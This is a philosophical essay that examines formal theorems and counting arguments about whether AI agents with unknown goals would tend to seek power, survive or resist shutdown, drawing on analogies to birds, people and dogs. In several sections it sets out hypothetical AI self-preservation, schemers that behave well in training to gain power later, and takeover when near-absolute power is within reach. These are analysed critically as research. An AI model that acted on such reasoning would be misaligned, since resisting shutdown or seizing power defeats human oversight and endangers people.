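Suppose biologists find that a bird stores surplus food when storing it is easy and safe, but eats it at once when rivals are likely to steal it. If the structure of the bird's options explains both findings, we should generalise from the two together. An AI system that can easily save spare computing time for later tasks is like the bird with a safe store, so the bird's behaviour is some evidence that the system will save the time. If other programs can use up whatever the system saves, we should expect it to use the time now. If saving the time requires breaking into another company's computers, the effort and risks are different, and the bird's behaviour is very little evidence of what the system will do.

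## Tarsney's ranking of situations by power

Gallow draws an agent's desires at random and then looks at particular decisions. Tarsney asks whether we can rank situations by how much power they give, so that an agent with unknown goals will tend to choose the higher-ranked of any two. We can do this for some pairs of situations, but for others no ranking predicts the choice unless we know something about the agent's goals.

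### Lotteries and random agents

Tarsney models a decision as a finite tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, and at others each branch has a fixed probability. Every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. The agent has a single utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model rewards accumulate along the way.

Suppose a walking club draws its holiday destination from a hat with one ticket each for the coast, the mountains and the city. A lottery is an assignment of probabilities to outcomes, and here each destination has a probability of 1/3. An ordinary member can't affect the draw, so she has only this lottery available. But Ana may remove one ticket before the draw. She can give any two destinations a probability of 1/2 each, or keep all three at 1/3 by removing a ticket at random. The set of lotteries available in a situation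 contains every lottery the agent could bring about by some strategy, including strategies that use chance.

The agent maximises expected utility, so it judges a situation by the best lottery available there. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption. Tarsney is sceptical of arguments that competition will produce such agents, including the common one illustrated by Omohundro's traveller, who goes round in circles at her own expense.

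To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney generates its utilities at random under three conditions:

- *Symmetry.* If we reassign the same utilities to different outcomes, the result is just as likely as the original.
- *Regularity.* We can't rule out any range of utilities in advance.
- *Non-uniformity.* The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, because such an agent would in effect have no goals.

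These conditions allow the utilities of different outcomes to be correlated, which Gallow's independence condition does not.

### Three strengths of convergence

A ranking of situations is weakly convergent if a random agent, given a choice between two situations, is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution of utilities that meets the three conditions. If two situations are equally good, the agent picks at random.

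Tarsney then defines four senses in which one situation can give more power than another.

| Relation | What the more powerful situation's set of lotteries must do | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Contain all the other situation's lotteries and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Contain all the other situation's lotteries, with room around them in every direction | Absolute |
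| Permuted inclusion | Pass the test for inclusion once we have swapped some outcomes in the other set | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Pass the test for interiority once we have swapped some outcomes in the other set | Strict |

An example of inclusion is an agent offered either a guaranteed trip to the coast or a free choice between the coast and the mountains. An agent that prefers the mountains will take the choice. An agent that prefers the coast gets the same trip either way, so it picks at random. Ignoring ties, half of random agents prefer the mountains, and half of the rest also take the choice, so three-quarters of all agents take it.

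The interiority condition closes this gap. From any lottery in the smaller set, an agent in the more powerful situation could shift a little probability from any outcome to any other, so it can always do better unless it values all outcomes equally. Ana's position is more powerful than an ordinary member's in this sense because she can remove whichever destination she likes least.

The permuted relations ignore which particular outcomes the agent can bring about. A free choice between the coast and the mountains gives more power than a certain trip to the city, because swapping the city with the coast turns the second situation into part of the first. Two-thirds of random agents would take the choice here. But Tarsney shows that permuted inclusion doesn't always produce a majority. Suppose an agent can go left or right:

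- Left gives the coast a probability of 1/2, the mountains 1/3 and the city 1/6.
- Right offers a choice between two lotteries. One gives the coast 1/3, the mountains 1/2 and the city 1/6. The other gives the coast 1/6, the mountains 2/3 and the city 1/6.

Going right gives more power because it offers the left-hand lottery with the coast and the mountains swapped, plus a second lottery. But every agent that prefers the coast to the mountains goes left, and every agent with the opposite preference goes right. The extra lottery helps only agents that would have gone right anyway, so a random agent is equally likely to go left or right.

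Permuted interiority restores the majority by changing the choices of agents that are nearly indifferent. Suppose going left gives a 50% chance of the coast, 30% of the mountains and 20% of the city. Going right swaps the chances of the coast and the mountains, but also lets the agent shift up to five percentage points from any destination to any other. An agent that values the coast at 1, the mountains at 0.9 and the city at 0 has an expected value of 0.77 if it goes left. If it goes right and shifts five points from the city to the coast, it has 0.80, so it goes right even though it likes the coast best. An agent that cares only about the coast still goes left, so the convergence is strict but not absolute.

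### Survival, information and resources

These definitions cover several of the means on Bostrom's list. Once an agent no longer exists, it can't affect anything, so only one lottery is available to it. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives at least as much power as death and usually more. That condition is an idealisation. Suppose the owners of a chess robot would use its parts to build two better robots if it were destroyed. The robot can't bring about the same result by surviving and doing nothing, so its survival no longer includes everything that its destruction would make possible.

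Information works in a similar way. Suppose there is a prize under one of two cups. Someone who has to guess has a 50% chance of winning. If she may look first, she can win for certain, lose for certain, or ignore what she saw and toss a coin. If looking is free, it adds to the lotteries she can choose from and removes none. Tarsney relates this to I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

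Resources such as money and computing power satisfy interiority if they raise the agent's chance of success at whatever it might attempt. Tarsney admits that this takes more idealisation. In Sharadin's example, a million dollars can't raise someone's chance of buying a stick of gum if they are already certain to succeed.

Tarsney argues that the results also show what an agent would risk to gain power, so they go beyond Gallow's remark about birthday candles, that power without a downside is useful by definition. Suppose Ana values the coast at 1, the mountains at 0.5 and the city at 0. The ordinary draw is worth 0.5 to her, and the right to remove a ticket makes it worth 0.75. If asking for that right might annoy the organiser into booking the city, she should still ask if the chance of that is below one in three. When one situation is more powerful than another by interiority, every agent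 with some preference among the outcomes would accept some such risk to gain that power, but when it is more powerful only by inclusion, some agents would accept none.

The greater difficulty is that real choices rarely satisfy either relation, because most actions close off something that another action would have left open. Gallow points out that even a longer list of options can have drawbacks, since it takes more effort to choose from and may make other people resentful. Tarsney accepts that the relations are very demanding but compares them to Good's theorem, which is informative even though it assumes free information and information is almost never free.

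### Why no complete ranking predicts choice

POWER assigns a number to the power of every situation, so that any two can be compared, but someone must first choose a distribution of reward functions. Tarsney considers a measure that needs no such distribution. For each set of outcomes, such as "the coast or the mountains", we find the highest probability the agent could give it, and then we average these probabilities over all the sets.

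The problem arises when the club lets Ana choose between removing one ticket, as before, and adding two tickets for a destination of her choice. If she adds them, the hat contains five tickets, so her chosen destination has a probability of 3/5 and the other two have 1/5 each. Neither privilege includes the other, even if we swap the destinations.

An easily pleased agent values two of the destinations at 1 and the third at 0. If it removes the ticket for the third, its expected utility is 1. If it instead adds tickets for one of the destinations it likes, its expected utility is 3/5 + 1/5, or 4/5. A hard-to-please agent values one destination at 1 and the others at 0. Its expected utility is 1/2 if it removes a ticket for a destination it doesn't like, and 3/5 if it adds tickets for the one it does.

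Tarsney's three conditions allow both a population in which almost every agent is easily pleased and one in which almost every agent is hard to please. The first population nearly always removes a ticket, and the second nearly always adds two. Whichever privilege a ranking puts higher, it will be wrong about one of these populations. The measure that averages over sets of outcomes gives about 0.69 for removing a ticket and 0.65 for adding two, so it fails for agents that are hard to please. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can avoid this problem, however it defines power.

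We need to know how much the agent values its second-choice destination. If the best destination is worth 1 and the worst 0, removing a ticket is better whenever the middle one is worth more than 1/3. This happens two-thirds of the time if the utilities are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. So we can predict the choice only by making an assumption about the agent's goals, which not knowing those goals doesn't by itself justify.

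### Absolute power and a world of rivals

Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. If Ana could choose the destination, she would have no reason to prefer either of the other privileges, even if she were easy to please. No situation is better than absolute power for any agent that maximises expected utility, and most situations are worse for most such agents.

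Nobody is likely to have this much power, but something close to it is nearly as attractive. Suppose Ana could name the destination with 98% reliability, and the club went to each of the other two 1% of the time. If she were hard to please, this would be worth 0.98 to her, far more than the 0.5 or 0.6 she could get from the tickets. If she were easily pleased, it would be worth 0.99, slightly less than the 1 she could get by removing a ticket. Near-absolute power can be worth less than an alternative, but never by much unless it has some other drawback.

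This is why Tarsney expects convergence to be more predictive for AI agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power. Such power would tempt most of them unless seeking it had serious drawbacks or their prospects without it were already very good. Tarsney adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry.

In a 2025 essay on when AI systems would have an incentive to seek power, Carlsmith reaches a similar view without theorems. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has to consider the chance of getting caught, her reluctance to lie and steal, life on the run, and how much she likes her job. If an AI system could take over the world easily and in many ways, most of these considerations would matter much less. It would hardly need to worry about failure, and it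 could probably find a method it didn't object to. It would then have an incentive to take over if it valued having done so even slightly more than its best alternative. The point about methods seems right for an agent that objects to lying or violence, but an agent that objects to ruling the world can't avoid its objection by choosing another method.

An agent surrounded by rivals of similar strength is closer to the employee's position. Tarsney writes that in today's human world, even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power, and that seeking power is risky and may rule out a quiet private life. A political career and a private life each offer things the other doesn't, so the four relations usually can't rank them. Rivals also make failure worse. Cappelen and colleagues note that countries deter one another through the damage each could do, which works only if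 they are roughly comparable in power.

It is uncertain which of these worlds AI systems will face. Carlsmith thinks a very rapid advance could plausibly give the first superintelligent system a decisive advantage, but points out that somewhat weaker AI systems would already exist and could help restrain it. They would restrain it much less if they joined forces with it.

### Whether Tarsney and Gallow disagree

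Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, while Tarsney finds partial support for one, mainly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney's agent can reach the same outcome by different routes and doesn't care which it takes. In Gallow's grand-world decisions, surviving and doing nothing is a different outcome from dying. So no two acts have a lottery in common, and neither inclusion nor interiority can rank them.

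Permuted inclusion still applies when Gallow's agent waits for more prizes instead of taking the first, because its later options contain a permuted copy of the option it gave up. Tarsney's result implies that a random agent is at least as likely to wait as to take the prize, which agrees with Gallow's finding that it usually waits. The two results can't be compared on whether agents tend to preserve their desires, because Tarsney assumes that the agent is certain its utilities won't change.

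Gallow and Tarsney also make different assumptions about goals. Reversing an easily pleased agent's utilities produces a hard-to-please agent, and Gallow's conditions make each agent and its reverse equally common. This rules out populations with more of one kind than the other, which Tarsney uses to show that no complete ranking works. Gallow can calculate probabilities in cases where Tarsney makes no prediction because Gallow assumes more about agents' goals.

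So the two results are compatible. Thorstad takes Gallow's work to show that we can't predict problematic power-seeking without substantive assumptions about an agent's nature and motives. Tarsney's incompleteness result supports much the same conclusion, even though Tarsney is more sympathetic to convergence. But weaker assumptions about an agent's goals may be enough if it has near-absolute power within reach.

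### Projecting from people who have rivals

Most evidence about power-seeking in people comes from situations where they have rivals, which is where Tarsney's results predict least. This limits what we can infer from human restraint. Thorstad denies that people refrain from seeking global power only because they expect to fail. That is plausible, but hardly anyone has ever had a real chance of such power, so it is difficult to tell how many people would still refrain if they did. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence about how an AI system with a real chance of global power would behave.

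Human ambition is hard to extrapolate to AI systems for a related reason. Suppose one job is secure but offers little prospect of promotion, while another could lead to the top of a company or to dismissal. Someone who would be content with most careers may take the first to avoid the worst outcomes, and someone who wants only to run the company may take the second. If most people in a survey chose the riskier job, the structure of the options alone wouldn't explain it, since easily pleased people would choose differently. We could expect AI systems to make the same choice only if we had reason to think their goals resembled those people's goals in this respect.

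The evidence is easier to use when one option includes everything another offers and has almost no drawback. A refundable train ticket at the same price as a non-refundable one allows the same journey and also lets the traveller cancel and get her money back. If people who don't calculate expected utilities still reliably buy the refundable ticket, that is some evidence that imperfect agents keep options open when they give up nothing by doing so. It would support a prediction that an AI system will save a backup copy of its work when storage is free. It would be much weaker evidence about whether the system would take storage that another program needs.

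## From most possible goals to the goals agents have

An easily pleased agent and a hard-to-please one can choose differently in the same situation, so we can't predict what agents will do without knowing which goals are common among them. In their theorems, Turner and colleagues count possible goals, but evolution, upbringing and training give agents only a tiny fraction of these. That fraction may not be typical, so most possible goals could favour power even if most of the goals agents have do not.

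### What permuted goals tell us about an agent

Thorstad illustrates the gap with an agent in the eight-state building. The agent values shutdown at 3, each left-hand room at 2, each right-hand room at 1, and the start and both halls at 0, so it prefers to shut down. Swapping the values of shutdown and a right-hand room would make it go right, while swapping those of shutdown and the left-hand room L1 would make it go left.

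There are 1,680 ways to assign these eight numbers to the states. Only 321 of them, or 19%, make shutdown the single best state to end up in for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. But Thorstad's agent has one set of values and acts on it. What it would do with other values doesn't affect its choice, so Thorstad calls facts about permuted goals "motivationally inert".

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) considers whether an agent's uncertainty could make the permutations matter to it. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that shutdown is worth 3 and a 10% chance that it is worth nothing. It will choose the action with the highest expected reward. That calculation already accounts for everything the agent is unsure about, so the permutations give it no further reason to do anything.

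The count must therefore concern other agents that the designers could easily have produced. On this reading, an agent that wants to shut down is a lucky result, because slightly different training would have given it one of the other arrangements, most of which don't favour shutdown. If so, anyone who trains many such agents should expect many of them to avoid shutdown. But this is a claim about how training produces values, and the 2021 model doesn't include training.

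Thorstad doubts the claim because of a human example. When an old lady wants to cross the street, Thorstad values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Some people may have these values the other way round, but it isn't plausible that Thorstad could easily have been one of them, given different parents, genes and schooling. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, the four values can be assigned to the four acts in 24 ways. Helping is the best option in only six of these, so three-quarters favour a crime. Yet having more crimes to choose from hardly makes Thorstad more likely to commit one.

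Thorstad thinks much the same is true of a superintelligent system, which would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. This is less secure than the human case because, as Thorstad recognises in a 2024 paper, knowing what is wrong differs from being motivated to avoid it. Language models' ability to reproduce human moral judgements is evidence only of the knowledge. Thorstad says that anyone who expects the motivation to be missing needs to argue for that. This is a fair criticism of the theorem, but it gives no reason to expect the motivation to be present.

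The example also compares a kindness with serious crimes. People raised to find robbery repellent usually still want an income, savings and some control over their own lives. So the objection weakens predictions of catastrophic power-seeking more than it weakens predictions of the common, limited sort.

### Dreamland and the description of states

Suppose engineers replace shutdown with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any dream state to any other in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either set of rooms. The theorem about keeping options open then implies that at least as many reward functions in every orbit favour entering Dreamland as favour going left, and the same is true of going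 right.

The agent can stay in any of 97 dream states or three other places. In any orbit whose rewards all differ, the best place to stay is in Dreamland for 97% of the members. When shutdown was a single state, it was the best place to stay for 25%.

Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. But then engineers could make agents safe by giving them a Dreamland to enter, so the theorem would not show a lasting danger. Or they could say that an intelligent agent would notice how similar the dream states are and value them all about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but defenders who give it must abandon the method that produced the result about shutdown. If 97 similar states should count as roughly one, we can't say how much the states outside shutdown should count until we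 know which of them the agent regards as similar.

The difficulty is general, because the count depends on how finely we describe the states. In an online discussion of the theorems, Turner gave the example of a reward that depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead. Swapping the two values then gives one goal that favours life and one that favours death. If the reward can differ between a thousand ways of being alive, only about one goal in a thousand favours death.

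A coarser description can also strengthen the tendency. Turner describes a small maze with two end states on the left and three on the right. The original theorem guarantees only that at least half of the goals in an orbit favour going right. But if the agent cares only about shapes on the floor, with a triangle on the left and a circle and a star on the right, at least two-thirds of the permuted goals favour going right.

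One way out of the dilemma is to count only the differences that agents care about. An agent that stays active might build a school, a factory or a garden, and agents with different goals will care which. It is hard to think of a goal that depends on which of 97 places the agent counts sheep in. If we count this way, survival keeps its advantage over both shutdown and Dreamland, for the same reason that better technology had an advantage in the dial example. But counting this way requires knowing something about agents' goals, which the original count was supposed to make unnecessary.

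### Counting when we know very little

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of Thorstad's objection by recognising that designers' choices make some members of an orbit more likely than others. They said we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking "in the absence of prior information". They added that even designers who try to specify a good reward function may find it hard to avoid harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that this last claim needs its own argument, because the theorem shows at most that designers should use some judgement.

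Counting does work when an agent's values are random. Beal and Smith studied a chess program that assigned a random value to each position, so it had no information about which positions were good. It still played better when it searched further ahead. A move that leaves more possible continuations is more likely to lead to a very high value, so the program tended to keep many moves available, which is useful in chess.

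The values that training produces may be far from random. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticized an argument by Carlsmith about "schemers", AI systems that behave well during training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith argued that, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer, because many different goals could lead a system to scheme but only fairly specific goals would lead it to do well in training without scheming.

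Belrose and Pope replied with a parody about arithmetic. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 problems of adding two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems, and a rule can answer all 992 correctly while giving any answer to the rest. The number of such rules has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of them get most new problems wrong. The trained network did generalise to new problems, although counting rules would lead us to expect a network that can't add.

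Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some networks to fail in this way. These networks got nearly every training example right but did little better than chance on new ones, whereas ordinary training produced a network with 98.5% accuracy. The bad networks also had settings close to those of the good one. Belrose and Pope infer that training is nothing like a random draw from all the networks that fit the data.

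They blame the principle of indifference, which says to treat possible outcomes as equally likely unless we have a reason to think some are more likely. The principle gives the right answer for dice because people make dice so that each face is equally likely to land up. But if we describe a die's position by its angle and treat every angle as equally likely, we should expect the die to come to rest on a corner quite often. If we divide the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives every event a probability of 50%.

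Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher and one of Belrose and Pope's critics, replied that their parody counts rules when it should count the ways of implementing each rule. If a program has 100 bits, a rule that takes 20 bits to write leaves 80 free, so 2^80 different programs follow it. A rule that takes 90 bits leaves only ten free, so about a thousand programs follow it. Counting programs gives far more weight to simple rules, such as ordinary addition, and so doesn't imply that networks will fail to generalise. Hubinger conceded, however, that nobody understands the settings of real networks well enough to do this count effectively.

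Steven Byrnes said in a comment on Belrose and Pope that, on this view, counting arguments and simplicity arguments are two forms of the same argument. The conclusion still isn't reassuring, because the simplest goal that fits a system's training may not be the one its designers wanted.

Carlsmith replied with the example of Bob, who went to a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, it seems reasonable to give a high probability that he went to a Chinese restaurant. Suppose we then learn that Bob recently played golf, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about his leisure, but Carlsmith didn't think this was a reason to ignore the number of restaurants. He agreed that evidence about Bob's tastes or, in the case of AI, about what training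 tends to produce could quickly outweigh any count.

This seems right, so "no evidence" is too strong. But the arithmetic example shows that a training process can completely override a count, and so does another CoinRun result. Moving the coin away from the end of the level in only a couple of per cent of training episodes stopped the agent from ignoring the coin, even though countless odd goals would still have fitted its training.

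*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from May 2026, compares the dispute to a puzzle about drawing a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we pick the two end points at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

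One commenter objected that goals friendly to humans would be rare under almost any way of sampling AI systems, unless someone built a preference for them into the method. The post's author replied that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet many such animals have evolved legs because legs were useful where they lived. Similarly, an aversion to power can be common among actual agents even if it is rare among possible ones.

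### How far a bias survives unequal odds

A tendency to seek power can persist when some goals are more likely than others. Suppose every goal that favours shutdown has *n* partners that favour survival, each at least 1/*k* as likely as the original goal, and no two of the original goals share a partner. The odds of survival against shutdown are then at least *n* to *k*. With 1,000 partners and a *k* of 100, they are at least 10 to 1. Krakovna and Kramar's result about goals that fit an agent's training is the case where *k* is 1.

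The guarantee is useless when the partners are extremely unlikely. Swapping the values of helping and robbing produces a goal that hardly any upbringing would lead to, so *k* is enormous. A preference for simple goals can also make *k* enormous. Suppose each extra bit in a goal's description halves its probability, and each swap takes 20 bits to describe. A partner could then be about a million times less likely than the original, so the guarantee would require more than a million partners for each goal. As a commenter on Turner's work pointed out, swaps in realistic environments may take far more than 20 bits. The tendency might still exist, but this argument wouldn't establish it.

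Turner has made a related criticism of the theorems. Designers reward things that a system can observe, such as dots eaten in Pac-Man or a solved Rubik's cube. Most permutations of the Pac-Man score would give one screen a high reward and a similar one a low reward, with no simple rule behind the difference, and no designer would choose them. Turner therefore counted only plausible reward functions. The argument still works if the necessary swaps always turn one plausible reward function into another.

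Whether reversing a goal removes the reason to seek power depends on the game. In the strategy game StarCraft II, players collect resources and spend them on buildings and armies. An agent rewarded for the resources it holds at the end has a reason to build up its position. Turner argued that an agent only ever penalised for holding resources would have no such reason, since it could simply spend what it had. A commenter replied that if two players started with huge stocks and competed to finish with less, each might first try to gain control over the other. Turner accepted that other games could give agents different incentives.

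A tendency to acquire resources may also hold across many goals even when its effect on humans does not. Thorstad discusses a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which the universe consists of regions, each with a stock of usable energy. An agent gives each region a weight and tries to maximise the weighted total of what remains in good order. If it gives the human region a weight of 1 and another region a weight of 3, it gains by taking energy from humans and using it elsewhere. If the weights are reversed, it gains by moving energy to humans. The agent has a reason to move resources in both cases, but whether humans lose depends on the weights, which designers may be able to influence.

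### Turner's later view

Turner came to accept that the theorems were about the wrong goals. In an early online exchange, a critic told him that thinking about optimal policies was misguided. The critic's example was that the best possible policy for human reproduction might require babies to be born with enormous amounts of knowledge, and studying that policy would teach us nothing about real babies. Turner replied that the theory was like a physicist's model of a cow as a sphere, a simplification that later work could correct. He later wrote that the critic had been right, and that ignoring the point was a serious error that made his work much less useful.

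He still thought the theorems were informative about an agent's internal goals. If a trained agent has its own model of the world, ranks the outcomes it can foresee and plans to reach the ones it ranks highly, the theorems can describe what most such rankings would favour. They don't directly describe the reward function used in training, which mainly serves to adjust the network and needn't become its goal.

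This answers the objection that real agents are not optimal for their reward functions, but not Thorstad's objection, because we still need to know which internal rankings training produces. Thorstad suggested that training might be very good at producing agents that follow rules and very bad at producing agents that plan for consequences. If so, training could succeed with almost any reward function and still not produce agents that seek power as a means. Turner himself later joked that the counting arguments in two of his papers were irrelevant.

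### Two different sources of goals

People get their goals from evolution and upbringing, while AI systems get theirs from training. So even if every person sought power, this would directly show only that the goals common among people favour it. To infer that AI systems would seek power too, we would need a reason to think that the goals common among them also favour it.

When people with different goals behave alike, that can be part of the reason to expect similar behaviour from an AI system. Someone who wants to open a bakery, someone who gives most of her income to charity and someone who plans to spend his retirement fishing may all keep some money in reserve. If they do so because it lets them deal with whatever happens, the behaviour doesn't depend on one particular human goal, and it would be less surprising to find an AI system with yet another goal doing something similar. But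 if only people who enjoy giving orders seek promotion, their behaviour is evidence about an AI system only if we have reason to think that it enjoys something comparable.

When all the plausible accounts of an agent's goal favour the same means, we can predict that it will use those means without knowing exactly what its goal is. Fodor argued that natural selection can't distinguish a frog that aims at flies from one that aims at small black dots, since both catch the same flies. Belrose and Pope use this example to argue that goals are only a way of summarising behaviour. But whichever description of the frog's goal is right, it has to stay alive and keep its sight to go on catching flies.

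This reasoning fails if the process that produced the goals also directly shaped the agent's attitude to power. Most things a dog could want are easier to get if it keeps hold of its food, but breeders and trainers can favour dogs that let people take the bowl away. A wolf guarding its food is poor evidence of how such a dog will behave, even though both face the same choice when someone reaches for the bowl. Similarly, designers might train an AI system to accept shutdown, or might make it more likely to resist by rewarding it for finishing tasks whatever the consequences. In either case, we would need to know what the training rewarded before using the behaviour of people or animals to predict what the system will do.

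## Whether the results identify one cause and one kind of behaviour

According to premise (3), people, animals and AI systems share a factor, option structure, that explains why they seek power. A theorem about option structure can't be that factor, because theorems don't cause anything. The philosopher Elliott Sober points out in *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* that biologists' models have an if/then form. They describe what will happen in a system that meets certain conditions, but not how often systems in nature meet those conditions. The theorems of Turner and colleagues have the same form, so premise (3) can be true only if they describe something in the world.

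Suppose a sparrow feeds beside a hedge with five gaps, so that it can escape from a hawk in several directions. The hedge and its gaps are the obvious candidate for the cause of its feeding there. But the sparrow uses at most one gap each time a hawk comes, and may never use some of them. It seems odd that a gap the bird has never used could help explain where it feeds.

### Explaining a result without tracing its history

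Some explanations work without tracing what actually happened. Many species have roughly equal numbers of sons and daughters, and *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio* sets out the usual reason. If daughters are rarer, a newborn female has better mating prospects than a newborn male and will on average have more offspring. Parents with a genetic tendency to have daughters will therefore tend to have more grandchildren, and the trait will spread. Its advantage disappears as the numbers even out. The same reasoning applies if sons are rarer, so the ratio settles at one to one.

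This is an equilibrium explanation. It doesn't mention the history of any particular population, because the ratio would have reached the same value from many different starting points. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives the everyday example of a cup of coffee that is at room temperature because it has sat in an office for hours. We don't need to know how hot it was to begin with. Sober argued in *Equilibrium explanation* (1983) that such explanations can succeed even when, in one sense, we don't know the event's cause.

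We can also give an equilibrium explanation without knowing the mechanism. Sober notes that the biologist R. A. Fisher built his model of the sex ratio without any evidence of genes for sex ratio. If power-seeking had an equilibrium explanation, that explanation might apply to both brains and trained networks.

However, the argument about the sex ratio includes a process that pushes the population back whenever it moves away from one to one. Turner and colleagues' 2021 theorems identify which actions are optimal for most reward functions, but they don't describe any process that moves an agent towards those actions. An equilibrium explanation of power-seeking would have to add one.

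Even then, the starting point might matter. Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* discusses Sober's example of a population with two traits, in which selection favours whichever trait is rarer. The population moves towards a stable mixture from almost any starting point, but if one trait has disappeared, selection can't bring it back. Similarly, selection can't favour storing food in a population where no animal stores any, and a learner that never waits can't discover the benefits of waiting.

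Sober used equilibrium explanations to challenge the view that explaining an event means describing some of its actual causes. Pendergraft replies that these explanations do give causal information, but of a more general kind, because they describe the constraints under which a system reaches equilibrium. This seems right about the sex ratio, because changing the constraints changes the result. Fisher's model assumes random mating, but in some wasps brothers compete to mate with their sisters. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1967 that mothers then do better to have mostly daughters.

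In *Program Explanation* (1990), the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit gave another account of how a structure can explain something. Suppose someone boils water in a sealed glass flask and the flask cracks. One molecule struck the glass hard enough to break a bond, but the temperature of the water made it almost certain that some molecule would. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, the temperature "programs" for the crack, much as a computer program ensures a result that the circuits then produce. The temperature adds to the explanation because the flask would probably have cracked even if that molecule had missed.

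The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* entry similarly distinguishes events that cause an effect from properties that are causally relevant to it. Neurons or network weights might cause power-seeking, while option structure programs for it. But the comparison with the flask is imperfect, because boiling water will crack most sealed flasks, whereas five gaps in a hedge have no effect on a bird that doesn't notice gaps and whose ancestors never needed any. If anything programs for power-seeking, it must be option structure together with a process that responds to that structure.

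### Changing the options

According to the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation, X causes Y in given circumstances if, roughly, some way of changing X would also change Y, without affecting Y by any other route. *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (Woodward 2008) uses this theory to discuss how mental states can have effects that the brain's physical states seem to fully account for. To test whether option structure is a cause in this sense, we change what the agent can still reach after an action, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent behaves differently.

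Suppose an animal can go through a left door to a room with one box or a right door to a room with three. Each box contains a different food, and the animal may open only one. It usually goes right. An experimenter then locks two of the boxes on the right. If the animal loses its preference for that side, the extra boxes were a cause of the preference. If it keeps going right, it may like the room, or it may not have noticed the change yet. The experimenter also has to check that the three boxes don't make the room smell more strongly of food, because the smell alone could make the animal go right.

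One could run the same experiment on a child or a robot, with something suitable in the boxes. If option structure is a common cause, locking the boxes should eventually change how each subject behaves.

The philosophers Peter Menzies and Christian List have used interventionism to argue for higher-level causes that are independent of their realizers, and *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy* disputes some of their conclusions. Premise (3) doesn't require this independence, because the boxes can make a difference to what an animal does even if they do so only through its brain.

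The test also shows that premise (3) is ambiguous. Omohundro's chess robot resists being turned off because it would play no more chess. If its owner could guarantee to turn it back on before every game, it would have no reason to resist, even though it could do nothing while it was off. If the owner instead kept it running and offered it a thousand activities but no chess, it would gain nothing by staying on. So an agent with one fixed goal needs the outcome it wants to stay achievable, regardless of how many other outcomes are. The number of achievable outcomes matters to an agent that doesn't yet know what it will want, and to an observer who doesn't know what the agent wants.

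Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, denies that we can explain an event by pointing out that most events of its kind turn out that way. If Woodward is right, counting the reward functions that favour staying on can explain why robots with varied goals tend to stay on, but not why a particular robot does.

### Deliberation, learning and selection

There are three ways the gaps in the hedge could affect where the sparrow feeds. It might foresee that a hawk could come from any side and see that the hedge offers several ways out (deliberation). It might have escaped more easily when it fed near hedges, through different gaps on different days (learning from reward). Or its ancestors might have survived more often if they liked hedges, in which case the sparrow needn't know anything about hawks (natural selection).

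Deliberation, learning and selection respond to different options. An agent that deliberates responds to the options it thinks it has. A man who wrongly believes that the back door is locked will sit near the front door, but he will change his mind as soon as someone tells him the truth. A learner responds to options it has already tried, and usually needs several attempts to adjust to a change. Selection responds to the options that earlier generations had, so an inherited liking for hedges may persist long after the hawks have gone.

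A more important difference for the theorems is that they compare many goals, while selection has only one standard, roughly how many descendants an organism leaves. Pacific salmon die after spawning once, which closes off all their other options, yet selection has favoured this life because it leaves enough offspring. So if selection leads many species to keep their options open, it must be because doing so helps them produce descendants in a wide range of circumstances, rather than because selection has a wide range of goals.

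Whether this makes one cause or three depends on what we want to predict. Cold weather can make a woman put on a coat because she sees snow outside. It can make a dog lie by the stove because the dog has been warm there before. It also explains why arctic foxes have thick fur, since earlier foxes with thin fur were more likely to freeze. Cold is a common cause of all three, and knowing this lets us predict that an unfamiliar animal in a cold place will have some way of keeping warm. But the woman takes off her coat when she comes indoors, while an arctic fox in a warm zoo still has more fur than it needs. To predict what happens when the weather changes, we have to know which process produced the response.

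Option structure seems to be a common cause in the same sense. It can act through deliberation, learning or selection, and the interventionist test would eventually detect it in each. This is enough for premise (3) if we add that some such process must be present, but not enough to project every feature of the behaviour from one kind of agent to another. If people keep their options open by thinking ahead, that is some evidence about how an AI system that also thinks ahead will act in an unfamiliar situation. A bird's inherited liking for hedges is much weaker evidence, because the bird might do nothing sensible in such a situation.

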